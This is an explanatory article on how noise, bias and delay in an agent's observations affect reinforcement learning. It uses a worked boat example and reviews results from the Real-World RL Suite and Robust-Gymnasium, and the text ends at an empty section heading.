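# Testing reinforcement-learning agents with noisy, biased and delayed observations

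## Noise, bias and delay in what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. In research, the environment is usually a simulator. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward.

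Most simulators give the agent an exact, up-to-date description of the task at every step. Few agents outside a simulator get this. A robot's gyroscope jitters, a glucose sensor may read low for hours, and a health agency plans using last week's case counts. Some test environments therefore deliberately make the agent's observations noisy (with random errors that average to zero), biased (with errors that do not average to zero) or delayed. No single remedy works for all three problems, and a task small enough to solve by hand shows why.

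### States, actions and rewards

The state is everything about the simulated task that determines what happens next. Take a boat that has to hold its place above a mark on the seabed and can move only along a line. Its state is one number, x, the distance in metres from the mark (negative to the left, positive to the right). Let the boat obey

x_(t+1) = x_t + a_t + w_t

where t counts the steps, a_t is the distance the agent moves the boat, and w_t is a random push from the waves. The pushes are independent of one another and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each step costs x², so two metres off is four times as bad as one metre off. The reward is minus the cost.

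*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history, which is called the Markov property. In an MDP, the agent may be uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows its current state.

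A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total if the run had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. The boat's task has no natural end, so it makes sense to measure the average cost per step over a long run.

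If the agent observes x directly, the best action is a_t = −x_t. The next state is then x_(t+1) = w_t, so the agent has cancelled the whole offset and only the newest push remains. The average cost is the variance of w, which is 1. No policy can do better, because each push arrives after the agent has acted. This randomness in how the state moves is called process noise, and no sensor would remove it.

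### Observations and beliefs

An observation, or reading, is what the agent sees at a step, and it may differ from the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. Transitions and rewards still depend on the true state, which the agent doesn't see. The standard reference for the framework in AI is a paper by Kaelbling and colleagues, though they say this part of it recapitulates work in operations research. Karl Johan Åström had described the case with discrete states in 1965.

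Under partial observability, the latest observation no longer sums up the past. As Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) put it formally in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, the probabilities of the next observation and reward given the latest observation and action can differ from the probabilities given the whole history. The history may therefore be worth keeping, but a memoryless agent acts only on the latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues call that approach naive and give the example of a robot in an office building that would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

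In principle the agent should keep a belief: the probability distribution over states given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1.

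Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at each end stops the agent from leaving the row. At first the agent gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. Square 1 now has a weight of 0.067, from failed moves that began in squares 1 and 2. Square 2 has 0.3, from successful moves that began in square 1. Square 4 also has 0.3, because an agent already at the east wall stays put nine times in ten. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.667 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east that does not reach the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent can tell that it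 is probably in square 4 even though every square it has seen looked the same.

A correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state. An agent can therefore treat the belief as the state, which turns the POMDP back into an MDP, though usually a much harder one. For the boat, the beliefs are simple enough to work out on paper.

The three disturbances, for the boat, are:

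- **noise:** o_t = x_t + v_t, where v_t is a random error with mean 0;
- **bias:** o_t = x_t + b, where b does not average to zero (a fixed offset here, though slow drift and under-counting are biases too);
- **delay:** o_t = x_(t−d), where d is the number of steps between a state occurring and the agent seeing it.

Noise, bias and delay leave the boat's motion and the cost unchanged, but they change what the agent sees, and this turns the MDP into a POMDP. We also assume that the agent does not see the cost while it acts, because it could use a cost of x² to calculate its distance from the mark.

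### Noise

Suppose the reading carries Gaussian noise of variance 2. An agent that trusts it and plays a_t = −o_t gets

x_(t+1) = x_t − (x_t + v_t) + w_t = w_t − v_t

The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the average cost is 1 + 2 = 3. The agent has replaced the real offset with the sensor's error.

Now let it correct only half of what it reads, a_t = −o_t/2. Then x_(t+1) = x_t/2 − v_t/2 + w_t. Write V for the long-run average of x². Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so V has to satisfy

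V = V/4 + 2/4 + 1

which gives V = 2. A timid correction beats a full one by a third.

Taking the action −o_t/2, the policy that Kaelbling and colleagues call naive, also beats every other policy here, including any with a memory. Suppose that before a reading the agent's belief is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2. The reading's error variance is also 2, so the agent should give its prior belief and the reading equal weight, which moves the centre of the belief to o_t/2 and reduces its variance to 1. The action −o_t/2 brings the centre back to 0, and the next wave adds 1 to the variance, so the agent returns to its original belief. Its past actions have already taken into account everything it learned from past readings, so memory adds nothing.

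This holds only if nothing limits how far the boat moves. If fuel were expensive, the agent would leave part of the estimated offset uncorrected, its belief would no longer return to 0, and it could use its last estimate to interpret the next reading. Noise always makes a task a POMDP, but whether the agent needs memory depends on the rest of the task.

### Bias

Take the noise away and let the sensor read two metres too high, o_t = x_t + 2. With a_t = −o_t,

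x_(t+1) = x_t − (x_t + 2) + w_t = −2 + w_t

The boat is as steady as before, but it stays around −2 instead of 0. Its average squared distance from 0 is the square of the offset plus the variance, 4 + 1 = 5.

Weaker corrections do not help this time. With a_t = −o_t/2, the boat obeys x_(t+1) = x_t/2 − 1 + w_t. Its centre m satisfies m = m/2 − 1, so m is still −2. Any gain (the fraction of the reading that the agent corrects) between 0 and 2 gives the same centre, because the boat comes to rest only where the reading is zero. The waves also move the boat more with a gain of 1/2, raising its variance from 1 to 4/3 and the cost from 5 to about 5.33. Averaging many readings, the standard treatment for noise, also fails because every reading contains the same error.

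Subtracting the bias does work. The policy a_t = −(o_t − 2) brings the cost back down to 1, the same as when the agent observes the full state. An agent that knows the bias therefore loses no information, and its task is a POMDP only formally. The difficulty arises when the agent does not know the bias b. The hidden state is then formally the pair (x, b), and the agent would need a belief about b, which it may not be able to form from the readings alone.

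### Delay

Late readings have several causes. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) separates the time it takes to collect and transmit an observation, to compute an action, and to send and carry out that action. These delays matter only if the system changes in the meantime, as a boat does when it moves.

With a delay of one step the agent sees o_t = x_(t−1), a perfectly accurate reading of where the boat was. Playing a_t = −o_t gives

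x_(t+1) = x_t − x_(t−1) + w_t

Leave out the waves and start with the boat at 1 for two steps. Each new position is the latest one minus the one before it, so the positions run

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

and the boat swings forever. The agent keeps correcting an offset that it has already corrected. With waves it is worse, because every push sets off a swing of its own that never dies down. The squares of those positions are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, an average of 2/3, so each push goes on adding about 2/3 to the expected cost at every later step. A boat that starts on the mark has an expected cost of 200 at step 300, and the figure keeps climbing.

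Timidity does help here. Let the agent play a_t = −k x_(t−1) for a fixed gain k between 0 and 1, so that x_(t+1) = x_t − k x_(t−1) + w_t. Again V is the long-run average of x², and C is the average of the product of two neighbouring positions. Multiplying the equation by x_t and averaging gives C = V − kC, so C = V/(1 + k). Squaring the equation and averaging gives V = V + k²V − 2kC + 1. Together they yield

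V = (1 + k) / [k(1 − k)(2 + k)]

This is smallest at k of about 0.47, where the cost is about 2.39.

An agent that remembers its last action can do better. It saw x_(t−1), it knows that it then moved the boat by a_(t−1), and so its best estimate of the present position is the sum of the two. If it cancels that sum, a_t = −(x_(t−1) + a_(t−1)), what remains is

x_(t+1) = w_(t−1) + w_t

and the cost is 2. No policy gets lower, since neither push has shown up in any reading by the time the agent acts. For a delay of d steps the same reasoning gives d + 1, provided that the agent remembers its last d actions. (All of this loss comes from the waves; on calm water the remembered actions would reveal the present position exactly.)

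The best cost under this delay equals the best cost under the noise above because in both cases the agent acts on a belief of variance 1, and the next wave adds another 1. The noisy agent forms that belief by shrinking its reading and can ignore everything else, while the delayed agent uses its reading unchanged but has to add what it has just done, which no sensor measures.

This also works for tasks other than the boat. Kaelbling and colleagues note that observations which depend on an earlier state still fit the POMDP framework, but they require a larger state space. If the delay is known and fixed, the task can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with the same optimum, so standard learning algorithms apply. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the modern statement of this result, in which the last observed state and the actions since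 then together form an "augmented state". The doctoral thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions and a delay of ten steps, there are nearly ten million augmented states for every original state. The thesis also gives the reason for hiding the cost from the boat's agent. If rewards arrive on time while observations arrive late, the reward gives the agent information about a state it has not seen yet.

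### One disturbance at a time

Each remedy so far was a policy suited to one disturbance. The table shows the average cost per step when an agent uses each policy under a disturbance it doesn't suit, based on the same kind of calculation as before.

| Policy | True state | Noise, variance 2 | Bias of 2 | Delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading: a_t = −o_t | 1 | 3 | 5 | no limit |
| Correct half: a_t = −o_t/2 | 1.33 | 2 | 5.33 | 2.40 |
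| Subtract the offset: a_t = −(o_t − 2) | 5 | 7 | 1 | no limit |
| Add the last action: a_t = −(o_t + a_(t−1)) | no limit | no limit | no limit | 2 |

The policy in the last row, which is the best under delay, performs very badly when readings are fresh, because a fresh reading already includes the effect of the last action and the agent counts it twice. If the boat starts one metre off on calm water, with no previous action, its offsets in metres are 1, 0, 1, −1, 2, −3, 5, and they keep growing. Only the half-correction is tolerable across most of the table, and it does not correct for bias.

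So an agent needs caution to deal with noise, outside knowledge to deal with bias, and a record of its own actions to deal with delay. If a test mixes all three disturbances, a tester can't tell from a single score which of these the agent lacks. On a real machine the disturbances come mixed, and often nobody has the true state to compare with. In a simulator, a tester can turn on one disturbance at a time and compare the result with a clean run of the same task. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) tests each difficulty on its own and then several together, on the grounds that real systems have latency and noise, while the usual simulator has full visibility and no delay. The accompanying software has separate switches for noise and delay, and separate delay settings for actions, observations and rewards.

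The usual tool for this is a wrapper, a piece of code between simulator and agent that alters observations, actions or rewards without changing the simulator's own code. In Gymnasium, the standard open-source interface for such environments, the "step" function takes the agent's action, computes the next state, and returns an observation and a reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) therefore describes an environment as roughly a POMDP. A wrapper can change the returned observation and reward before they reach the agent. Users can also chain wrappers to combine their effects, according to *Wrappers*, a page of the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium manual.

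A wrapper meant to add one disturbance can also introduce another. One example in Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* adds a random number between 0 and 0.1 to each reading of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A tester who copied that line to imitate sensor noise would also add a bias of 0.05, which is larger than the typical size of the noise. The ready-made delay wrapper on the same page returns zeros until the first real reading is due. In CartPole, zeros mean a cart at the centre with the pole upright and at rest, so the agent's first few readings in each episode are wrong as well as late.

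## The Real-World RL Suite: sensor faults and delays added to simulated robots

Researchers added noise and delay to simulated machines before anyone packaged these faults for general use. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, presented rllab, a set of 31 tasks in which an agent mostly steers a simulated machine by applying forces. Five of the tasks are textbook problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and each also comes in three partially observable versions. The first hides all velocities, and the second changes physical quantities, such as the length of the pole, from episode to episode. The third adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the readings and delays each action by three simulation frames, which is 0.15 or 0.06 seconds depending on the task.

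An error of 0.1 is large for some readings and small for others. In pole balancing, an episode ends when the pole leans by more than 0.2 or the cart strays more than 2.4 from the centre. A typical error is therefore half the limit for the angle, but about a twenty-fourth of the limit for the position.

Duan and colleagues gave most of their agents recurrent networks for these versions. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can combine past readings with past actions. These agents could find better solutions than memoryless ones, but they were harder to train.

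We can't measure the effect of noise and delay from the scores, because the clean and disturbed tasks also differ in episode length, type of network and amount of training. In pole balancing, an agent gets at most 10 points per step. A clean episode lasts up to 500 steps and a disturbed one up to 100, which leaves less time for the pole to fall. Averaged over the whole of training, an algorithm called TRPO scored 97% of the maximum on the clean task and 61% on the disturbed one, while a close relative called TNPG scored 80% and 92%. The disturbed task always combines noise and delay, so we can't separate their effects either.

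### Four robots and two agents

Researchers at Google and DeepMind released the Real-World RL Suite, which has separate switches for noise and delay, in 2020. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) explained the motive in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*. Sensor noise, delays and wear degrade the data a controller receives, and a robot or car may then act on that data with catastrophic results. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) give the full account in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, the journal version of *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They name nine challenges: learning from little data, coping with delays, handling many readings and actions at once, respecting safety limits, acting on partial or shifting information, serving several goals, deciding fast enough, learning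 from old logs, and explaining decisions to the people in charge.

The experiments use four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks with a maximum return of 1,000. In cartpole, the agent has to swing a pole upright and keep it there, using 5 readings and 1 motor command. The two-legged walker has 18 readings and 6 commands, the quadruped has 78 and 12, and the humanoid has 67 and 21. The readings omit some of the physics simulator's state, so even without added faults or delays the tasks aren't strictly MDPs, but agents can still control the bodies well.

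The agents were trained with two algorithms that were strong at the time, D4PG and DMPO. D4PG learns a single action for each observation, while DMPO learns a probability distribution over actions. In the published settings, the policy networks have three plain layers and no recurrent part, so both agents appear to be memoryless. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the baseline a naive learner that was not designed for these challenges.

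Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds, and its score is the mean return over the last 100. There was no separate test. The agent met the same disturbance from its first episode to its last, and the score comes from the policy as it was still training. So the results measure how well an agent learns under a fault. They don't tell us how an agent raised on clean readings would cope when a sensor fails, which is one of the cases that a later benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, covers. (In one side experiment the team did take a D4PG agent trained without disturbances and change its surroundings, and in many cases it failed completely. But they changed the physics, such as the length of the pole, and left the sensors alone.)

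### How the wrapper makes each fault

To delay observations, the wrapper keeps them in a queue. At each step, it adds the newest observation and gives the agent the one from n steps earlier. Rewards have a separate queue with its own length. Actions are queued too, so at each step the simulator carries out the action the agent chose n steps earlier.

To simulate noise, the wrapper adds a new random number with mean zero to each reading at each step. The user sets one standard deviation for all the readings, so the wrapper has the same difficulty with angles and positions as rllab.

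Stuck and dropped sensors each have two settings, a probability and a duration. At each step, each reading may independently develop the fault, which then lasts for the set number of steps. A stuck reading repeats its last value. In the terms used for the boat, this is a delay that grows by one step at every step until the sensor recovers. A dropped reading becomes zero, so its error is minus the true value. For a quantity that is always positive, such as a height, that error is always negative, so it is a bias.

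It is also the closest of the suite's sensor faults to a bias. The suite can gradually lengthen a pole over many episodes, but it has no option to make a sensor drift or read two metres too high.

### The order of the steps

When a tester combines several of these faults, the wrapper has to apply them in some order. One workable order for a single step is:

1. Pass the agent's action to the simulator, which computes the next state and the reward.
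2. Copy the true readings and add fresh noise to the copy.
3. Replace any stuck reading with the last value sent, and any dropped reading with zero.
4. Put the result into the queue and take out the observation from n steps earlier.
5. Give the agent that observation, together with a reward computed from the true state.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe each fault but not the order in which their software applies them. Swapping steps 2 and 3 changes the task.

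In the example of the boat on calm water, suppose the position sensor's noise has variance 2 and the sensor sticks for ten steps. If the wrapper adds the noise before freezing the reading, the agent receives the same number ten times. All ten copies contain the same error, so their average still has an error variance of 2.

Now let the wrapper freeze the clean position and add fresh noise at every step. The agent receives ten different numbers scattered around one true position, and their average has an error variance of 2/10 = 0.2. An agent that remembers its own moves can work out from that where the boat is now. A working sensor would have given it exactly the same precision, because on calm water ten fresh readings, corrected for the known moves, also average to a variance of 0.2. The tester has switched on a sensor fault, and for this agent it costs nothing. (With waves it costs something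 again, because the frozen position goes out of date.)

The order also affects whether an agent can detect the fault. Noisy readings almost never repeat exactly, so an agent with memory can recognise a frozen reading if the noise was added before the freeze. A dropped reading of exactly zero stands out even to an agent without memory, but noise added afterwards turns it into a small number that could plausibly be genuine. Adding a noise wrapper after Gymnasium's delay wrapper has the same effect on the zeros that the delay wrapper sends at the start of an episode.

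Either order can be right, depending on the fault being simulated. A program that crashes and keeps resending its last message freezes a reading that already contains noise. A fuel gauge with a jammed float, read by noisy electronics, gives fresh noise around a frozen value. The tester has to decide which fault to imitate and report the choice, since the two settings would otherwise look identical in a paper.

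The position of the delay matters less. A queue releases each observation once, so the agent's readings have the same statistics whether independent noise is added before or after it. The exception is a wrapper that repeats the first observation while the queue fills, because the agent can then average the repeated readings to reduce noise added after the queue.

### What single faults did

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed observations and actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Returns fell as the delays grew, but late rewards did much less harm than late observations or actions. On most tasks, return dropped clearly only when the reward was 100 steps late, though the humanoid's return dropped at shorter delays. They suggest that an agent can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, but that this is harder with a complicated body. A late reward also leaves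 the best policy unchanged, because the agent still sees the present state and its actions take effect at once. The delay only makes that policy harder to learn.

The paper plots returns under single faults as curves, but its settings give some reference points. The agents still scored close to their fault-free returns with only one of these faults: an observation or action delay of 3 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or a 1% chance that a reading sticks or drops out for one step. D4PG performed poorly with a delay of 9 steps or observation noise of 1.0.

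Noise did little damage when it was confined to extra, irrelevant readings. In another experiment, the team left the real readings clean and added up to 100 dummy readings, each a random number with variance 1. Both agents still reached their best performance on cartpole, walker and quadruped, though learning was sometimes a little slower on walker. Over thousands of episodes, a network can learn to ignore an input that never helps, but it can't ignore a noisy joint angle because it needs that information.

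Stuck and dropped sensors both lowered the final return considerably. When the faults were mild, stuck sensors did less harm, even though, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, the underlying information is the same. A likely reason is that a joint moves only a little in one or two steps, so a stuck sensor's reading is still nearly right, while the zero from a dropped sensor may be far off. The size of the error matters because a memoryless agent acts directly on whatever number it receives.

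### Why late observations and late actions look alike

The two agents did about equally badly with late observations and with late actions. The boat shows why. When its agent corrected a fraction k of a reading one step old, the boat obeyed

x_(t+1) = x_t − k x_(t−1) + w_t

With a one-step action delay, the agent sees the current position and orders −k x_t, but the boat carries out the previous step's order, −k x_(t−1). This gives the same equation as a one-step observation delay, because in both cases the boat responds to its position one step ago.

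What differs is the timing of the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the reward that the agent receives at step t as r(s_t, a_(t−n)) for an action delay of n steps and r(s_(t−n), a_t) for an observation delay. Under an action delay, the agent has just chosen a_t, but the reward it receives is for the action it chose n steps earlier. Under an observation delay, a_t takes effect at once and its reward arrives at once. (The simulator still computes that reward from the present state, so s_(t−n) in the formula is best read as the state that the agent is looking at.)

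To the agent, an action delay of n steps is the same as an observation delay of n steps combined with a reward delay of n steps. In both cases, it sees some state s_k, chooses an action that takes effect in state s_(k+n), and gets the reward for that action n choices later. Only the beginning and end of an episode differ. Reward delays of 20 steps or less hardly hurt these agents on most tasks, so action and observation delays had to give similar results there. On the humanoid, where late rewards do hurt, action delay should therefore be worse than observation delay, but the paper doesn't single out such a gap.

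An agent that remembered its recent actions could compensate for either delay, as the boat's agent did. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention earlier work by Hester and Stone (2013), who included recent history in the state given to the controller of a robot vehicle with slow brakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not give their own agents this history, so their delay curves combine the unavoidable performance loss from late information with the loss from having no memory.

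### All the faults together

For the last experiment, the team combined nearly all the difficulties at three levels. The easy level uses settings that did little harm separately. Observations and actions are each delayed by 3 steps and rewards by 10, noise of 0.1 is added to readings and actions, and each reading has a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out, in either case for one step. This level also adds 10 dummy readings and small changes to the robot's body between episodes. The medium level delays observations and actions by 6 steps each and rewards by 20, with noise of 0.3 and a 5% chance of each fault, lasting five steps. The hard level raises the delays to 9 and 40 steps, the noise to 1.0, and the chance of each fault to 10%, lasting ten steps. Each action the agent chooses is also repeated for two steps at the medium level and three at the hard level.

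The mean returns were:

| Task | Agent | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cartpole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Quadruped | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Quadruped | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

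At the easy level, both agents lost about half their return on cartpole and walker, and DMPO never learned to make the humanoid walk. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the combination surprisingly difficult, since each part did little harm on its own. Adding up the settings makes the result less surprising.

The observation and action delays add up. An agent that sees the state from 3 steps ago and whose action takes effect 3 steps from now is controlling the body with information 6 steps old. The easy level therefore already has the equivalent of a medium delay, and the medium and hard levels have total delays of 12 and 18 steps.

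Sensor faults also add up. The quadruped has 78 readings, and each can fail in two ways. With a 1% chance of each fault, the chance that every reading is fault-free at a given step is 0.99^156, or about 21%, even without counting the dummy readings. At the hard level, a fault that starts with probability 0.1 and lasts ten steps affects a reading about 53% of the time, if it can start only in a working sensor. If sticking and dropping occur independently, only about 22% of readings are free of both, and those still carry noise with a standard deviation of 1.0.

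The quadruped kept the largest share of its return at the easy level, even though it had the most sensors that could go wrong. It also coped best in a separate test that repeated each action for several steps, which the team attributed to its stability. A four-legged robot stays upright through a few bad commands that would make a humanoid fall. The body's stability seems to matter more here than the number of wrong readings.

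The table is limited as evidence, partly because its standard deviations are large. DMPO's easy score on the quadruped is 568 with a standard deviation of 211, and D4PG's apparent improvement there from medium to hard is well within the spread. More seriously, the table doesn't show how much each of the dozen settings affected a score such as 482 on cartpole. Removing one fault at a time from the easy level would have shown which fault lowered scores the most. The best possible score with the same readings is also unknown, so one can't tell how much of the loss a better agent would recover, though on the hard level it may be rather little.

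### Scores from 2020

D4PG and DMPO both date from 2018, so the table is best read as a record of how plain memoryless agents of that generation performed. The paper also reports results on the combined faults for one newer algorithm, CRR, from 2020, which learned from logged episodes instead of acting in the simulator. On logs from the easy level, CRR learned a useful policy for the quadruped, though not the best one, and failed on cartpole and walker. The team left out the humanoid because their DMPO agent walked too poorly to produce logs worth learning from.

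Dulac-Arnold and colleagues invited others to beat their scores on the twelve combined tasks, but published runs with more recent agents are hard to find. A software index entry for Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020) shows that, as of March 2025, the code had last been changed in August 2020. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a newer collection of tasks, lists the suite among related work, with the objection that it and similar suites simulate some of the difficulties of real tasks without directly addressing a real problem.

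## Robust-Gymnasium: disturbances during training, during testing, or both

The agents in the Real-World RL Suite's experiments faced the same faults throughout, but Robust-Gymnasium lets the tester choose when a disturbance occurs. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a common test bed for robust reinforcement learning, which seeks policies that keep working when conditions change. Its more than sixty tasks, drawn from eleven existing sets, include walking robots, mazes, robot arms and hands, tasks with safety limits, and tasks in which several agents control one body.

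### The disruptors

The benchmark adds a separate module to each task, with three parts called disruptors. At step t the simulator produces the state s_t and the reward r_t. The observation-disruptor turns these into D_s(s_t) and D_r(r_t), and the agent receives only those values. The agent chooses an action a_t, the action-disruptor changes it to D_a(a_t), and the simulator carries out the changed action. The environment-disruptor alters the rules the simulator uses to compute the next state and reward.

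Gu and colleagues give time delays as one reason for including an observation-disruptor, D_s. But D_s receives only the current state, so as defined it can't return an earlier one, and none of their experiments delays an observation.

The disruptors have four modes. In the random mode, the disruptor adds a number drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. In the adversarial mode, another program picks the disturbance to lower the agent's return. Both modes work for observations, rewards, actions and the environment. The other two modes apply only to the environment. An internal shift changes the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance changes the robot's surroundings, such as the wind or the position of a table.

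In the random mode, the user sets the mean of the Gaussian or both ends of the uniform range, so this mode produces noise if the mean is zero and bias if it isn't.

A disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode, or at fixed or random intervals. On Ant-v4, a four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues added errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the readings during training. Errors at every 50th step lowered the return more than errors at every 100th.

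### Four combinations of training and testing

Gu and colleagues define an "in-training" design, with the disturbance present in both training and testing, and a "post-training" design, with the disturbance present only in testing. The other two possible combinations are a disturbance only in training and no disturbance in either.

The boat from the first section gives a number for each. Suppose that training always finds the best policy for the readings it uses. With clean readings that policy is a_t = −o_t, and with noise of variance 2 it is a_t = −o_t/2. The average costs per step, where lower is better, are:

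| | Tested clean | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained clean | 1 | 3 |
| Trained with noise | 1.33 | 2 |

Each cell answers a different practical question:

- Trained clean, tested clean (1): how well can the agent do the task when nothing is wrong?
- Trained clean, tested with noise (3): what happens if a sensor gets worse after deployment and nobody retrains the agent?
- Trained with noise, tested with noise (2): how well can the agent do if its developers know about the noise in advance?
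- Trained with noise, tested clean (1.33): what does the agent's caution cost if the sensors turn out to be good?

Half of the rise from 1 to 3 remains even with the best policy for noisy readings, and the other half comes from using a policy that doesn't suit them. Reporting only the 3 makes the noise look more harmful than it has to be, while reporting only the 2 leaves out how badly the clean-trained agent does with noise it wasn't trained on. The ranking of the two policies also changes between tests, with the clean-trained one ahead only in the clean test.

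Comparing designs requires the same disturbance in each. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a noise scale of 0.05 when noise was present only in training, but 0.02 when it was present only in testing, so a difference between the two results could come from the design or from the amount of noise.

Researchers can also disturb both training and testing, but in different ways. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) therefore separates tests that use the training noise from tests that use noise with another distribution. The distinction mattered for a robot hand in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026). The policies trained with zero-mean errors of about 1 cm in the estimated state, and their performance stayed above 60% when the errors grew to 3 cm. On a task with a syringe, however, adding a large constant offset reduced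 performance below that of a baseline that used only the hand's sense of its own position. Training with zero-mean noise had not prepared the policy for bias, as the boat example would also suggest.

### Noise in the readings of a running robot

The main experiment on disturbed observations uses HalfCheetah-v4, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions and earns reward for running forward. Gu and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The policy network had two plain layers and no memory, so it chose each action from the current reading alone. Training lasted three million steps, with three random seeds.

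They then added Gaussian errors with mean zero to either the readings or the actions, during testing only. The average returns were:

| Where the noise was | None | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 5,751 | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | 5,751 | 3,790 | 3,072 |

The smaller amount of observation noise reduced the agent's return by 84%, and the larger amount reduced it by 89%. For action noise, the reductions were 34% and 47%. An error of 0.1 in a reading isn't meaningfully the same size as an error of 0.1 in an action, so these results don't show that readings matter more than actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the robot's dynamics absorb an action error before it reaches the next state.

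Returns also fell when the noise was present throughout training as well, but Gu and colleagues report a larger drop for agents that first encountered it in testing. They show the results for noise during training as learning curves, not final figures. They also don't test the noise-trained agents on clean readings, so the fourth cell of the table is missing for observation noise.

Gu and colleagues did test the effect of adding reward noise only during training. Agents trained with reward noise of 0.1 and 0.15 scored 6,812 and 6,351 in clean tests, against 5,751 for the agent trained without it. With three seeds, these gains of 18% and 10% may be partly luck. Gu and colleagues label this result "post-training" too, although that is the opposite of how they define the term. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that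 the result compares differently trained policies and doesn't measure how a fixed policy degrades. Reward noise in testing would not affect this agent's behaviour, since the trained policy doesn't use the reward to choose actions.

The paper's other results also show noisy readings lowering performance, but they are harder to compare. SAC, another standard algorithm, had a lower return on HalfCheetah when it trained with noise. PCRPO and CRPO, two algorithms for tasks with safety limits, did worse on a walking robot with noise of 0.3. On a multi-agent version of HalfCheetah, using five seeds, Gu and colleagues tested MAPPO with noise of 0.05 and 0.1 but IPPO with 0.05 and 0.2, so the two algorithms can be compared directly only at 0.05. MAPPO's return dropped less when only some of the agents received noisy readings.

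### Whether it helps to train with noise

For PPO on HalfCheetah, training with the noise seems to have helped, but an earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart at several levels of noise and tested each policy at several levels, which covers all four designs. As soon as they added noise to the readings in training, the return dropped to nearly zero. Even in tests with a lot of noise, policies trained with little or none almost always did better than those trained with more.

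Glossop and colleagues doubled training to two million steps to check whether the noisy tasks needed more of it, and the policies trained with disturbances got worse. The team reports this check only for noise in the forces acting on the pole, so longer training might still help when the readings are noisy.

Later results are mixed on whether training with noise helps. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* found that even mild observation noise during training seriously harmed SAC on a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) describes agents trained without noise that beat noise-trained agents in noisy tests, though the noise was in the state transitions, not the observations. By contrast, in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), language-model agents trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool feedback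 improved in both clean and noisy tests.

In principle, training on the test noise can't be a disadvantage, because any policy that an agent can learn from clean readings is also available to an agent that trains with noise. When the agent trained on clean readings does better on a noisy test, the training algorithm has failed to find a policy at least as good for the other agent. Whether this happens depends on the algorithm, the task and the amount of training, so a tester can't predict it from the noise level and has to run both rows of the table.

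### Methods designed for robustness

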